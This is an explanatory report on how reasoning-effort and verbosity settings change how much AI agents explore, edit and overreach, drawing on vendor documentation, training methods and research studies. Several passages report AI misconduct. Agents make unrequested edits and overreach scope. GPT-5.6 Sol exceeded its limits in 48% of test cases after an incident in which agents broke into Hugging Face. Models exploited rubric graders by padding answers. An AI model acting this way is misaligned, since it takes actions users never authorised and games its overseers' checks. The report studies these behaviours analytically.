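# Reasoning effort settings and how widely AI agents explore and edit

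## What effort, verbosity and scope mean

Reasoning effort is a setting that lets a user tell a language model how much work to do on a request. Developers usually offer a few named levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists low, medium, high, xhigh and max for the company's current flagship. A separate setting, verbosity, controls how much visible text the model writes. Both settings also apply when the model works as an agent, calling tools such as a file reader or a web search and reading their results in a loop until it stops. Someone who raises the effort on an agent might get longer thinking, more files read, a bigger change to the code, or changes that nobody wanted. People tend to call all of these "scope", although an agent can do a lot of one and none of another.

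### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, prompts and limits. Anthropic's coding product Claude Code and the much smaller mini-swe-agent are both harnesses. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request to run something, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces its next output from the longer conversation.

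Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to one file's failing tests. The model runs the tests in the shell, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again. It then reports in plain text that all three pass, and the loop ends because this output contains no tool call. The five tool calls fall into the phases that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. A browsing agent runs the same loop but uses other tools to search, open pages and, on some sites, fill in forms or place orders.

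The full record of a run is its trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Researchers can measure edits by comparing the files before and after a run, but they need the trajectory to count reads because reading doesn't change the files.

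Any measure of an agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the harness. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 trajectories of coding agents. Under Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its recognised edits with the harness's own editing tool. Under a generic harness, it made only 37.0% that way, and much of the rest through shell commands. A fair test of effort must therefore hold both the model and the harness fixed.

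### What the settings set, and what a cap does

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before giving the visible answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that models can also generate these tokens between tool calls. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons and, according to the models' developers, how readily it calls tools.

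The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation says this is true of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The available levels also vary. OpenAI's API reference lists seven, from none to max, but some models support only some of them. If the user doesn't set a level, a default applies, which is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on most other Claude models.

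OpenAI introduced verbosity as a separate parameter with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, it affects the length of the final answer, not the thinking. In OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6, its values are low, medium and high. If a model has no such parameter, a user can ask for short answers in the prompt, and this report uses "verbosity" to cover those instructions too.

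A hard cap is different because software enforces it whatever the model is doing. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of a specification for programs that call language models, defines one cap on the tokens a model may generate for a response and another on the tool calls it may make. Caps can stop work partway through. When a response reaches its token limit, OpenAI returns it as incomplete, possibly before the model has produced any visible text. A limit of two tool-using turns on the session described above would have stopped the agent after it read the files but before it edited anything. Avilla's *Budgets* (2026) recommends an enforced spending limit for unattended agents because a web research task can drift into fetching another hundred pages.

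Effort does not set a hard limit on tokens. At low effort, a Claude model still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher level. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget, which falls between effort and a hard limit. The model sees a running countdown of the tokens left for the whole task but can exceed the budget. In the experiments in later sections, a trajectory can be short because the model stopped early or because the harness stopped it, and only the first is evidence about effort.

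### Exploration, edit size and overreach

**Exploration** is listing, searching and reading files or pages without changing them. The crudest measure is the number of tool calls, which also includes edits, test runs and failed attempts. That number depends heavily on how the agent groups its actions, since one shell command can print five files, so an agent that makes half as many calls may not read half as much. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task under the generic harness and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol only 12.8, which they interpret as a shift to more compressed sequences of actions.

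Counting reads can overstate how widely an agent explores, because ten reads may be ten slices of one file. Such partial reads are now common. In the same data, Claude Opus 4.6 used a command that prints a chosen range of lines for 6.9% of its reads, and Claude Opus 5 for 57.7%. Counting distinct files avoids this problem, but it gives a glance at four lines the same weight as a careful reading of the whole file, and it may miss a search that prints matching lines from forty files. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) addresses part of the problem by coding whole-file browsing, targeted reading and searching as separate kinds of step. For browsing agents, the equivalent counts are searches and distinct pages opened, which have much the same weaknesses.

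**Edit size** is how much the agent changes. One can count edit events (calls that modify a file), files changed or lines changed. The number of edit events is a poor measure of how much the result differs from the original. An agent that writes a line, sees an error and rewrites the line has made two edits, but only one line has changed in the end. A single script can also rewrite twenty files in one event. Counting lines changed is more reliable, but reformatting a file can change every line without altering what the program does.

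These counts also depend on how accurately a program classifies the actions in a trajectory. Badertdinov and Golubev checked their program on 500 actions against labels on which at least five of six language models agreed. It matched the labels for the kind of action 82.4% of the time, but for the kind of change an edit made only 68.8% of the time. They therefore treat their counts of file writes, which are the most relevant to edit size, as rough proxies.

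The number of changed lines doesn't show by itself whether an edit was too big, since renaming a function throughout a codebase can require changing hundreds of lines. For bug fixes, a better measure is how much the agent's version differs from the smallest fix that works. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) uses a version of this measure to study over-editing, where a fix works but changes more code than necessary. In one case from the paper, changing a single line fixes the bug and passes all five tests. GPT-5.4's fix also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60, many of them to check the input.

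Measuring excess edits requires a known smallest fix. Zhu and colleagues have one because they planted the bugs themselves in working functions, but a request such as "tidy up this module" has no single smallest fix. Even with planted bugs, a repair can differ greatly from the smallest fix without containing unnecessary changes. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 passing repairs with large excess edits. Of the cases they could decide, 82.3% contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

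**Overreach** is an action or change that the request neither asked for nor needed. It is the hardest of the three to measure because someone has to compare each change with the request, not just inspect the files. In a sample policy from OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6, what the agent may do depends on how the request is worded. If a user asks for a diagnosis, the agent should inspect and report without changing anything. If the user asks for a fix, it may edit and run harmless tests without asking, but it needs confirmation for purchases, destructive actions or a material expansion of scope. Under that policy, even a correct one-line fix is overreach if the user asked only for a diagnosis. An agent can also overreach without editing a file, for example if a browsing agent places an order when asked to compare prices.

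Two careful judges will not always agree on borderline cases, such as a new test for the bug, which some teams would insist on and others would delete. Over-editing is the closest thing to overreach that a program can count, but it is only a proxy.

### One bug, two runs

Suppose a program prints a monthly sales report, and a user writes, "The report leaves out the last day of the month. Fix it." The fault is in the line `for day in range(1, days_in_month):`. Python's `range` stops one short of its second number, so in a 31-day month the loop ends at 30. The smallest fix is to change the second number to `days_in_month + 1`. Here are two invented runs that both repair the report.

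Run A reads the report file and its test file, changes the line, and stops.

Run B reads those two files and seven more: the helper that supplies the number of days, and six files that use the report. It changes the line. Then it makes a single edit in one of those six files, renaming the variables `d` and `t` to `day` and `total` at six places on four lines. It runs the tests, which pass, and stops.

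| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 3 | 12 |
| Distinct files read | 2 | 9 |
| Share of calls spent on exploration | 67% | 75% |
| Test runs | 0 | 1 |
| Edit events | 1 | 2 |
| Files changed | 1 | 2 |
| Lines changed | 1 | 5 |
| Distance from the smallest fix, in tokens | 0 | 6 |
| Changes neither requested nor needed | none | the renaming |

Run B is larger on every row, and most of the difference is easy to justify. The bug might have been in the helper, if it returned 30 for a 31-day month. One of the six other files might have been adding the missing day by hand, in which case the one-line fix would have made the program count that day twice. The agent in Run A checked neither possibility, so although its fix is right, it had less reason to be confident in it. Running the tests, which is neither exploration nor editing, is ordinary care.

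The renaming, however, is the only overreach in either run, and it accounts for all of the extra edit size. The new names may well be better, but the user didn't ask for them, the fix doesn't depend on them, and somebody now has to review four more lines in a file that had nothing wrong with it.

If one of the six files had been adding the day by hand, a correct fix would have had to change that file too. Run B could then have changed two files and five lines without overreach, and its scores on edit events, files and lines would have been the same. The stricter measure that Zhu and colleagues use can also miss overreach. It compares single functions, so applied to the function with the bug, it would give both runs a zero because the renaming happened elsewhere.

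### Two expectations about effort

It is easy to argue for opposite answers to what raising the effort should do to these numbers.

One expectation is that more effort widens both exploration and editing. A model that spends more tokens makes more calls and reads more files, so it sees more untidy or suspicious code that it might change without being asked. Anthropic's remark that Claude Opus 4.7 keeps to what the user asked for at lower effort levels is consistent with this. High effort would then tend to produce all of run B, including the renaming.

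The opposite expectation is that more effort makes an agent more careful and its edits narrower. The agent would use the extra calls to find the cause and check the fix. A model that has read the surrounding files has less need to add code for cases that can't arise, and one that reviews its changes before finishing has a chance to undo an unnecessary renaming. At high effort, an agent would then, for example, read nine files, run the tests once and change one line.

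Both expectations include more reading, so even a large increase in tool calls and files read can't show which is correct. Distinguishing them requires evidence from the lower rows of the table, taken from runs with the same model, harness and task but different effort levels.

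## What developers say the settings do

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that an agent explores more at higher effort and less at lower effort, and that at low effort it is quicker to stop and ask the user something. They say much less about edits. Anthropic warns in two places that effort affects whether an agent goes beyond the request, and OpenAI's closest statement is a remark about stray tool calls. Both companies presumably have internal measurements, so their descriptions deserve some weight. But most of the claims are advice to customers, with words like "tend to" and "might" and no data attached.

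### Current levels and defaults

Most current models share five levels, but their defaults differ. The Claude rows in this table come from Anthropic's effort documentation, the GPT-6.1 rows from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and the last row from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*.

| Model | Effort levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
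| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-5.4 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh | none |

GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also default to medium, according to OpenAI's reasoning guide. The company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reject requests that set the effort to none.

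Switching to a newer model can change the effort level for a user who never touches the setting. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high, while Opus 5.5 defaults to one step lower. The default rose from none in GPT-5.4 to medium in GPT-5.5. If an agent reads more files after a user switches models, the cause could be the new model or the new level.

The same setting name can also mean different things on different models. Anthropic describes medium effort on Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable to high effort on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For several newer models, it tells users to test the levels again rather than reuse an old setting.

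Two other options resemble effort levels but work differently. OpenAI's pro mode adds further model work at whichever effort level the user picks. Around the launch of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described an entry in Claude Code's effort menu called ultracode, which combines the xhigh level with standing permission to launch workflows that use several agents. An agent may read far more files under ultracode because other agents are helping it, so such runs are weak evidence about the effect of effort alone.

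### Exploration and tool calls

Anthropic defines effort as control over every token that Claude generates, including explanations and tool calls as well as thinking, so the setting has an effect even when a user has switched thinking off. At lower levels, Anthropic says, Claude tends to make fewer and terser tool calls and to combine several operations in one call. It also starts work without announcing a plan. Because one call can combine several operations, fewer calls need not mean less reading. At higher levels, Claude may make more calls, explain the plan first and summarise its changes in detail.

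Hallie (2026), a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, writes in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that effort controls how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a long task before checking in. After a failed run, she advises a higher effort level if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and a more capable model if it had the right context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong.

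Hallie expects the effect to depend on the task. In her example, Claude plans to investigate three possible causes of a bug and finds that the first is the right one. It will typically drop the other two, though at higher effort it is more likely to check them anyway. But she says that high effort generally doesn't increase the work on simple tasks. OpenAI likewise says that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks across the effort levels. If both are right, an experiment that uses only easy bugs will show little difference between levels, and that result won't apply to hard ones.

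Anthropic says Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early when it runs at low effort with a long agent prompt. For Claude Opus 4.7, it advises pairing low effort with an explicit checklist if the task has several parts, and it recommends starting at xhigh for exploratory work such as repeated tool calls and detailed web searches.

OpenAI made its most explicit claims in 2025, about GPT-5. Its prompting guide for that model describes effort as control over how hard the model thinks and how readily it calls tools. Lowering effort reduces "exploration depth" and is the first remedy the guide lists for limiting tangential tool calls. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* lists several causes of tool calls that don't advance the answer, including effort set too high, tools with overlapping descriptions, and prompts that reward thoroughness. If an agent searches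 too much at high effort, the prompt may therefore be the cause.

The troubleshooting guide also describes what happens when GPT-5 overthinks a trivial request: it keeps weighing options and delays its first tool call. This kind of exploration makes the run longer and uses more tokens, but it may not increase the number of files read.

OpenAI's later descriptions of effort emphasize thinking. Its current reasoning guide defines effort as guidance on how much to think during a task, and for GPT-5.4 OpenAI defines it as the number of reasoning tokens the model generates before a response. The advice on choosing a level still mentions tools. OpenAI suggests none for tasks that don't benefit from chains of tool calls, low for work that involves tools or search, and xhigh for deep research and long agent runs. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which includes the guide to GPT-5.6, recommends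 max for demanding tasks that need "more exploration and verification". OpenAI therefore continued to link effort to wider exploration after GPT-5, but in vaguer terms.

Neither company claims that more exploration is always better. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 shows most of its capability gain at the high setting, and that further gains are uneven. It also says that the max setting can lead Opus 4.7 to overthink some tasks. OpenAI says that the right level for GPT-5.4 depends on the kind of task.

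### When the agent asks and when it decides

Both companies connect effort with how often an agent consults the user. Hallie says that at low effort, Claude will ask for more context before it spends tokens working something out. OpenAI recommends raising the effort if developers want GPT-5 to act more autonomously and ask fewer clarifying questions, and adding a prompt that tells the model to keep going when it is uncertain. Because OpenAI recommends the two together, its advice doesn't show how much the effort setting would do by itself.

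An agent that asks fewer questions makes more of the decisions itself. In the sales report example from the previous section, a quarterly report in the same program might also leave out the last day. If the developers are right, a high-effort agent is more likely than a low-effort one to find this second bug, and more likely to decide what to do about it without asking. If it fixes both reports, the user gets a change that nobody requested, although many users would be glad of it. The idea that higher effort can lead to overreach in this way is an inference from the companies' separate claims about exploration and autonomy.

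The choice of model can also matter. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions. It attributes this to the model's design and suggests that users who want fewer interruptions change the prompt.

### Edit size and overreach

In a tutorial on the effort setting in the Claude app, Anthropic says one sign of too much effort is that "the scope expands past what you asked for". Another is that Claude reaches a correct answer, keeps checking it and ends up rejecting it. Anthropic tells users who notice these signs to turn the effort down and see whether the problems go away.

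The other statement is about Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic says limits its work to what the user asked for at lower effort levels. Anthropic extends its advice on that model to Opus 4.8. It doesn't say how often the model exceeds the request at high effort, which would be useful to know because it recommends xhigh as the starting point for coding on both models. Anthropic's advice on newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, doesn't repeat the statement, perhaps because those models behave differently or perhaps because nobody carried the sentence over.

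Too little effort can also produce results the user didn't want. In the tutorial, Anthropic says the signs of too little effort are missed instructions and long tasks that end before they are finished. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it recommends high effort where strict instruction following matters. Agents generally leave out things the user asked for at low effort and add things the user didn't ask for at high effort. However, an agent at low effort could also overreach if it misses a restriction such as "don't touch the other files".

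Anthropic is less direct about edit size, but two of its remarks imply that edits grow with effort. One is that higher effort might produce more comprehensive code comments. In the sales-report example, a high-effort agent could add two lines above the loop to explain why `range` needs the extra day. The program would behave the same, but the edit would grow from one changed line to three.

In the other remark, Hallie advises a higher level if Claude gives up partway through a refactor (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). An agent that finishes a 20-file refactor edits far more than one that stops after eight files, and the user asked for all of those edits. Larger edits at high effort could therefore come from unrequested comments or from work that a low-effort run left undone, and counting changed lines isn't enough to tell which.

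OpenAI's remark about tangential tool calls concerns what the agent does before it answers. Many of those calls are probably searches and reads, so the remark gives little reason to expect a bigger final change. OpenAI does describe something close to overreach in GPT-6 Astra, whose thoroughness can lead to broader tests than a small coding task requires. But OpenAI presents this as a tendency of the model and suggests prompting it with guidance on when tests are worth writing. It doesn't say there that a lower effort level would help.

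### What verbosity changes

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 writes longer, more structured code with inline explanations at medium and high verbosity, and shorter code with minimal commentary at low verbosity. Medium is the default. OpenAI suggests high for extensive refactoring and low for focused pieces of code such as a database query.

OpenAI says that lowering the verbosity setting leaves the model's approach to reasoning mostly the same, though the more concise answers can be better or worse. If that also holds when the model works as an agent, lowering verbosity should shorten what it writes but leave its searching and reading roughly unchanged. Lowering reasoning effort should reduce both its writing and its searching and reading.

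The effect on code makes edit sizes harder to compare. One agent might write a function in 15 lines, while another takes 30 to do the same job because it explains each step. Someone counting lines could mistake that for a difference in scope. However, OpenAI's description is about generating code, and a small repair to existing code leaves less new code for the setting to affect.

The verbosity parameter sets only a general range for how much the model writes, and prompts can still adjust the amount within that range. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used prompts this way to get brief messages and fuller code from the same model.

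Anthropic is less consistent about whether effort affects the length of a reply. Its general description says that effort affects text as well as thinking, and its tutorial lists wordier answers with no gain in quality as a sign of too much effort. But it also says that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies and doesn't reliably shorten Claude Opus 5's, and it tells users of both models to control length through the prompt. The general description was already in the earlier version of the documentation, which listed neither model, so it may fit older models better. With the newer models, a short final message doesn't reliably show how much work the agent did.

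### The figures developers publish

Both companies tell customers to compare effort levels on their own tasks. Anthropic's tutorial suggests running a familiar task at the default level, then one level lower, and comparing the results across three types of task. It asks users to note how long each run took, how complete the answer was and how much they had to revise. These measures would reflect unrequested changes only if the user noticed and removed them.

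An illustration in Hallie's article shows the same prompt producing roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort as on the lower-effort path. The caption doesn't identify a model or a task, and Hallie labels the curves elsewhere in the article as illustrations, not real benchmark data. Even if the sevenfold difference had been measured, it would be weak evidence about exploration. A request to read a file takes only a little output, however long the file is, because the contents come back to the model as input. The model could produce seven times the output by making many more reads, or by making the same reads with much longer thinking between them.

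OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6.2 compare models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal benchmark of long professional projects, with 22% fewer output tokens. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Both models ran at max effort, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of changing the effort level.

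The launch's main comparison with a competitor varies both the model and the effort setting. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra ran at xhigh and Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score also covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113. Some of the difference in cost may come from the settings, but these figures can't show how much.

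OpenAI also measured overreach for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, using a test based on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Because the result compares two models, it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have kept to its limits more often at low effort. The test also targets more serious overreach than an unrequested renaming, so a model could pass it every time and still tidy up files that the user never mentioned.

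## How models are trained to follow an effort setting

Developers teach models to follow effort settings during post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and uses tools. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can tie effort to length by subtracting a little from the score for every token, and subtracting less when the prompt specifies high effort. If the penalty applies to everything the model writes, rather than only its thinking, it also discourages an agent from reading and editing files.

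Most of the public detail comes from developers of open-weight models, who release a model's parameters for anyone to download.

### Labels, examples and cut-offs

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models that take their effort level from the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. A line such as "Reasoning: low" sets the level, and a higher level makes the reasoning longer on average. OpenAI describes the training for this in three sentences, without giving the reward or saying whether tool calls count towards the length.

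The effort setting affects work with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the larger model solved 47.9% at low effort and 62.4% at high effort. The gain could come from better thinking before each tool call, from more calls, or both.

A model can also learn effort levels by imitation. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, describes using gpt-oss-120b to help generate example answers at three effort levels, then training the model to reproduce them. Each level has its own marker around the reasoning. The resulting answers were fairly consistent in length at low and medium effort but varied widely at high effort, which the developers take as a sign that the model can adjust to the difficulty of the problem.

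With this kind of imitation, the new model learns whatever habits the examples contain. If the high-effort examples included unrequested improvements to the code, the model could learn to make them at high effort too. This training also doesn't penalize the model for using more tokens.

Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of open models, on examples with and without thinking, and a flag in the prompt chooses between the two modes. Software can limit the thinking by cutting it off at a chosen number of tokens and inserting a sentence that tells the model to give its solution now. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the model was not specifically trained to answer from unfinished reasoning, and that this ability emerged from training on the two modes together.

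Qwen3's budget is therefore a hard cap, not an effort level the model has learned to follow. It limits only thinking tokens, so an agent under such a cap could still make as many tool calls as its harness allowed, with less thought before each one.

### Length penalties and token costs

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more elaborate method. The models in this series, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have a non-thinking mode and two thinking modes called Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, with a different length penalty and context window for each mode. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, so a smaller one also limits how much an agent can read.

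DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model by distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers. The student writes its own attempts. At each token, the training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teachers and adjusts the student to reduce the difference. The quantity it minimises is

L = Σ wᵢ · D(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and wᵢ is the weight given to teacher i. The length penalty doesn't appear in this formula. The student picks up its sense of how long to work from teachers that had already adapted to their penalties.

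DeepSeek says that the different penalties and windows lead to different lengths of reasoning. It doesn't give the formula for the penalty or specify which tokens the penalty covers, so it's unclear whether a specialist was penalized for a long tool call. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy and output length both rise steadily with effort on both reasoning and agentic benchmarks.

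Think Max also adds an instruction to the start of the system prompt, in which DeepSeek demands "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to test its logic against every edge case. The instruction is about thinking, but an agent might also apply it to the code and add input checks like those in GPT-5.4's oversized fix from the first section. A setting that changes the prompt could therefore enlarge edits for reasons unrelated to how heavily training penalizes tokens.

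Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, takes effort as a number. According to Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, the value ranges from 0.0 up to but not including 1.0. Low is 0.3, medium is 0.6, high (the default) is 0.9 and xhigh is 0.99. Software puts the value in a system message. A value of 0.0 steers the model towards answering without reasoning, but it may still reason. The limit on output length is a separate setting.

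The researcher Sebastian Raschka adds in his notes on the model that training paired this system message with a penalty per token. The penalty presumably falls as the effort value rises. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling in various coding and agent harnesses, with randomised sets of tools. If the penalty applied there, the model could have learned when a search or a file read was worth the tokens it used. The company plots Inkling's performance against all the tokens it generates, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the penalty covers tool calls as well as thinking.

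Much less is public about how closed models are trained to follow an effort setting. Anthropic's and OpenAI's customer documentation describes how the settings change behaviour, but not what reward produced the change. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3, one of its closed models, but that doesn't reveal how it trained either model to follow an effort setting. Anthropic says effort covers every token Claude generates, which would fit a training penalty on all output. OpenAI defines effort for GPT-5.4 as the number of reasoning tokens, which would fit a penalty on thinking alone. Both inferences are guesses, because they rely on descriptions of the finished product.

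### What a cost per token predicts

The effect of a token cost is easiest to see in a simplified model, which is an inference from the disclosed methods and not any developer's formula. Suppose training rewards an agent as follows:

reward = success − λ × tokens

Success is 1 if the result passes the check and 0 if it fails. λ (lambda) is the penalty for each token, and "tokens" means everything the model generates, including its tool calls. Lower effort levels have a larger λ.

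An extra step raises the chance of success by some amount and costs λ times its length. It increases the expected reward only if

added chance of success > λ × tokens in the step

Suppose an agent could read one more file before fixing a bug, which would use 100 tokens and raise its chance of success by 0.02. At low effort, with λ = 0.0003, the token penalty is 0.03, so the agent does better to skip the file. At high effort, with λ = 0.00005, the penalty is only 0.005, so the agent does better to read it.

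Suppose the agent could also do an optional refactoring that takes 1,000 tokens and raises the chance of success by 0.01. The penalty for those tokens is 0.3 at low effort and 0.05 at high effort, so the agent should skip the refactoring at both. The refactoring would be worthwhile only if the penalty per token fell below 0.00001, a fifth of its high-effort value. A change that did nothing for success, such as the renaming in the sales report example, would not be worthwhile at any penalty above zero.

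A penalty on tokens should therefore, by itself, lead an agent to explore more widely at high effort, but it gives the agent no reason to make unrequested edits. Reading takes few tokens and is often useful, while unrequested edits usually take more tokens to write and, by definition, aren't needed for the task.

This prediction depends on which tokens the penalty covers. A penalty on generated tokens doesn't count a file's contents, because the model receives them as input. The table shows what the agent should do if the file is 3,000 tokens long and neither step involves extra thinking.

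| Tokens that carry a cost | Read the file at low effort | Read the file at high effort | Refactor at low effort | Refactor at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Everything the model generates | no | yes | no | no |
| Everything generated, plus tool results | no | no | no | no |

If only thinking is penalized, neither step incurs a penalty, and even the refactoring is worthwhile because it adds a small chance of success. An agent trained this way might act more at low effort, for instance by running a test to learn something it could have worked out by thinking. If tool results are also penalized, reading this file incurs a penalty of 0.155 even at high effort, which is far more than the reading is worth. Only the middle row produces the pattern Anthropic and OpenAI describe, in which the agent reads more at higher effort, although different numbers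 would move the boundaries in the bottom row.

### How the prediction could fail

Real rewards measure more than whether a result passes or fails. For work that a test can't check, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of what a good result should contain. Thinking Machines found that rubrics mostly reward completeness in practice, and that a model can exploit them by adding plausible facts in case some match the list. The company added another grader to penalise false claims. This happened with written answers, but a rubric for code could similarly reward extra tests, comments or tidying.

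Suppose such a grader adds 0.06 to the reward for the refactoring. With the 0.01 from success, the refactoring is now worth 0.07, which is still much less than its token penalty of 0.3 at low effort but more than its penalty of 0.05 at high effort. The same penalties now produce overreach, but only at high effort. The grader creates the preference for extra changes, and the lower penalty lets the model act on it.

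Exploration can also change how useful an edit seems to the agent. An agent that finds a second fault, such as the one in the quarterly report, may judge that fixing it will help the result pass. The agent acts on that judgement even if it is wrong.

Low effort can also lead to over-editing, because tokens are a poor measure of how much an edit changes. A short shell command can delete a directory, and finding the one faulty line in a function may take more tokens than rewriting the whole function. Suppose a careful fix takes 1,500 tokens and succeeds 95% of the time, while a quick rewrite takes 600 and succeeds 80% of the time. The rewrite has the higher expected reward under the low-effort token penalty (0.62 against 0.50), but the careful fix does under the smaller high-effort penalty (0.875 against 0.77).

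The simplified model also implies that an agent should stop when further steps add nothing, whatever its effort level. But *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents generally spend more at higher effort, even on tasks they solve at every level. An agent can't see the grader's verdict while it works, so another check may still look worthwhile. Alternatively, training may have taught it to work longer when the prompt contains a higher level, without much regard for the value of each step. If so, the habit could extend to edits as well as reads.

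### Thinking instead of acting

At higher effort, an agent could also spend the extra tokens thinking about what the files probably contain and never open them. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning models are prone to overthinking, which they defined as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. If higher effort makes overthinking more common, a high-effort agent might read no more than a low-effort one, or even less.

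The experiment ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read roughly 4,000 trajectories, without being told whether the fix had worked, and scored each from 0 to 10 for overthinking. It looked for long plans with little action, several dependent actions issued at once without waiting for results, and runs that ended because the model predicted the outcome instead of checking it. To test the method, four human experts scored 20 of the trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

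Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. That is about 1.6 times as high, not the "nearly three times" stated in the paper's introduction. Models with higher scores also resolved fewer issues. This correlation doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, since a weak model may both misread its environment and write bad fixes. Cuadron and colleagues found more overthinking in smaller models and suggested that these models struggle to understand the environment.

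The comparison of effort levels by Cuadron and colleagues suggests that higher effort doesn't make a model think instead of acting. OpenAI's o1 had an average overthinking score of 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort. Cuadron and colleagues describe the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages imply about 14%. They report that the difference is statistically significant, although scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 3 at both levels. o1 also resolved more issues at high effort, 29.1% compared with 21.0%, but the cost rose from $400 to $1,400.

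Even this result is weak evidence of how many files o1 opened. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the model's scores are based on its visible actions, some of which are hard to interpret. If o1 combined operations or stopped early at low effort, as Claude models can, its attempts to save tokens might have been scored as overthinking.

The harness mattered more than the effort level. When o1 at high effort used the API's built-in format for tool calls instead of writing its actions as text, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its solve rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. That drop in overthinking score was about four times the difference between low and high effort. On a separate test of tool calling over several turns, the built-in format raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubted that the format alone explained the improvement.

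The study's models, which include o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are also old, dating from 2024 and early 2025. Cuadron and colleagues suggested that training models to use tools might reduce the problem, and developers have since done a lot of that training. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and run code, and DeepSeek-V4 keeps its earlier reasoning throughout a session with tools, so it doesn't have to reconstruct its plan after each user message.

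A newer experiment found some evidence that long thinking can keep models from acting, though in a game and not in coding. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests whether teams of models can communicate well enough to take the right actions on a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash played 216 episodes each with thinking off, with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and with no cap. Teams never acted in 71 episodes with thinking off, 36 with the cap, and 51 with no cap. Removing the cap left more teams inactive, but it also raised the success rate from 30.6% to 59.7%.

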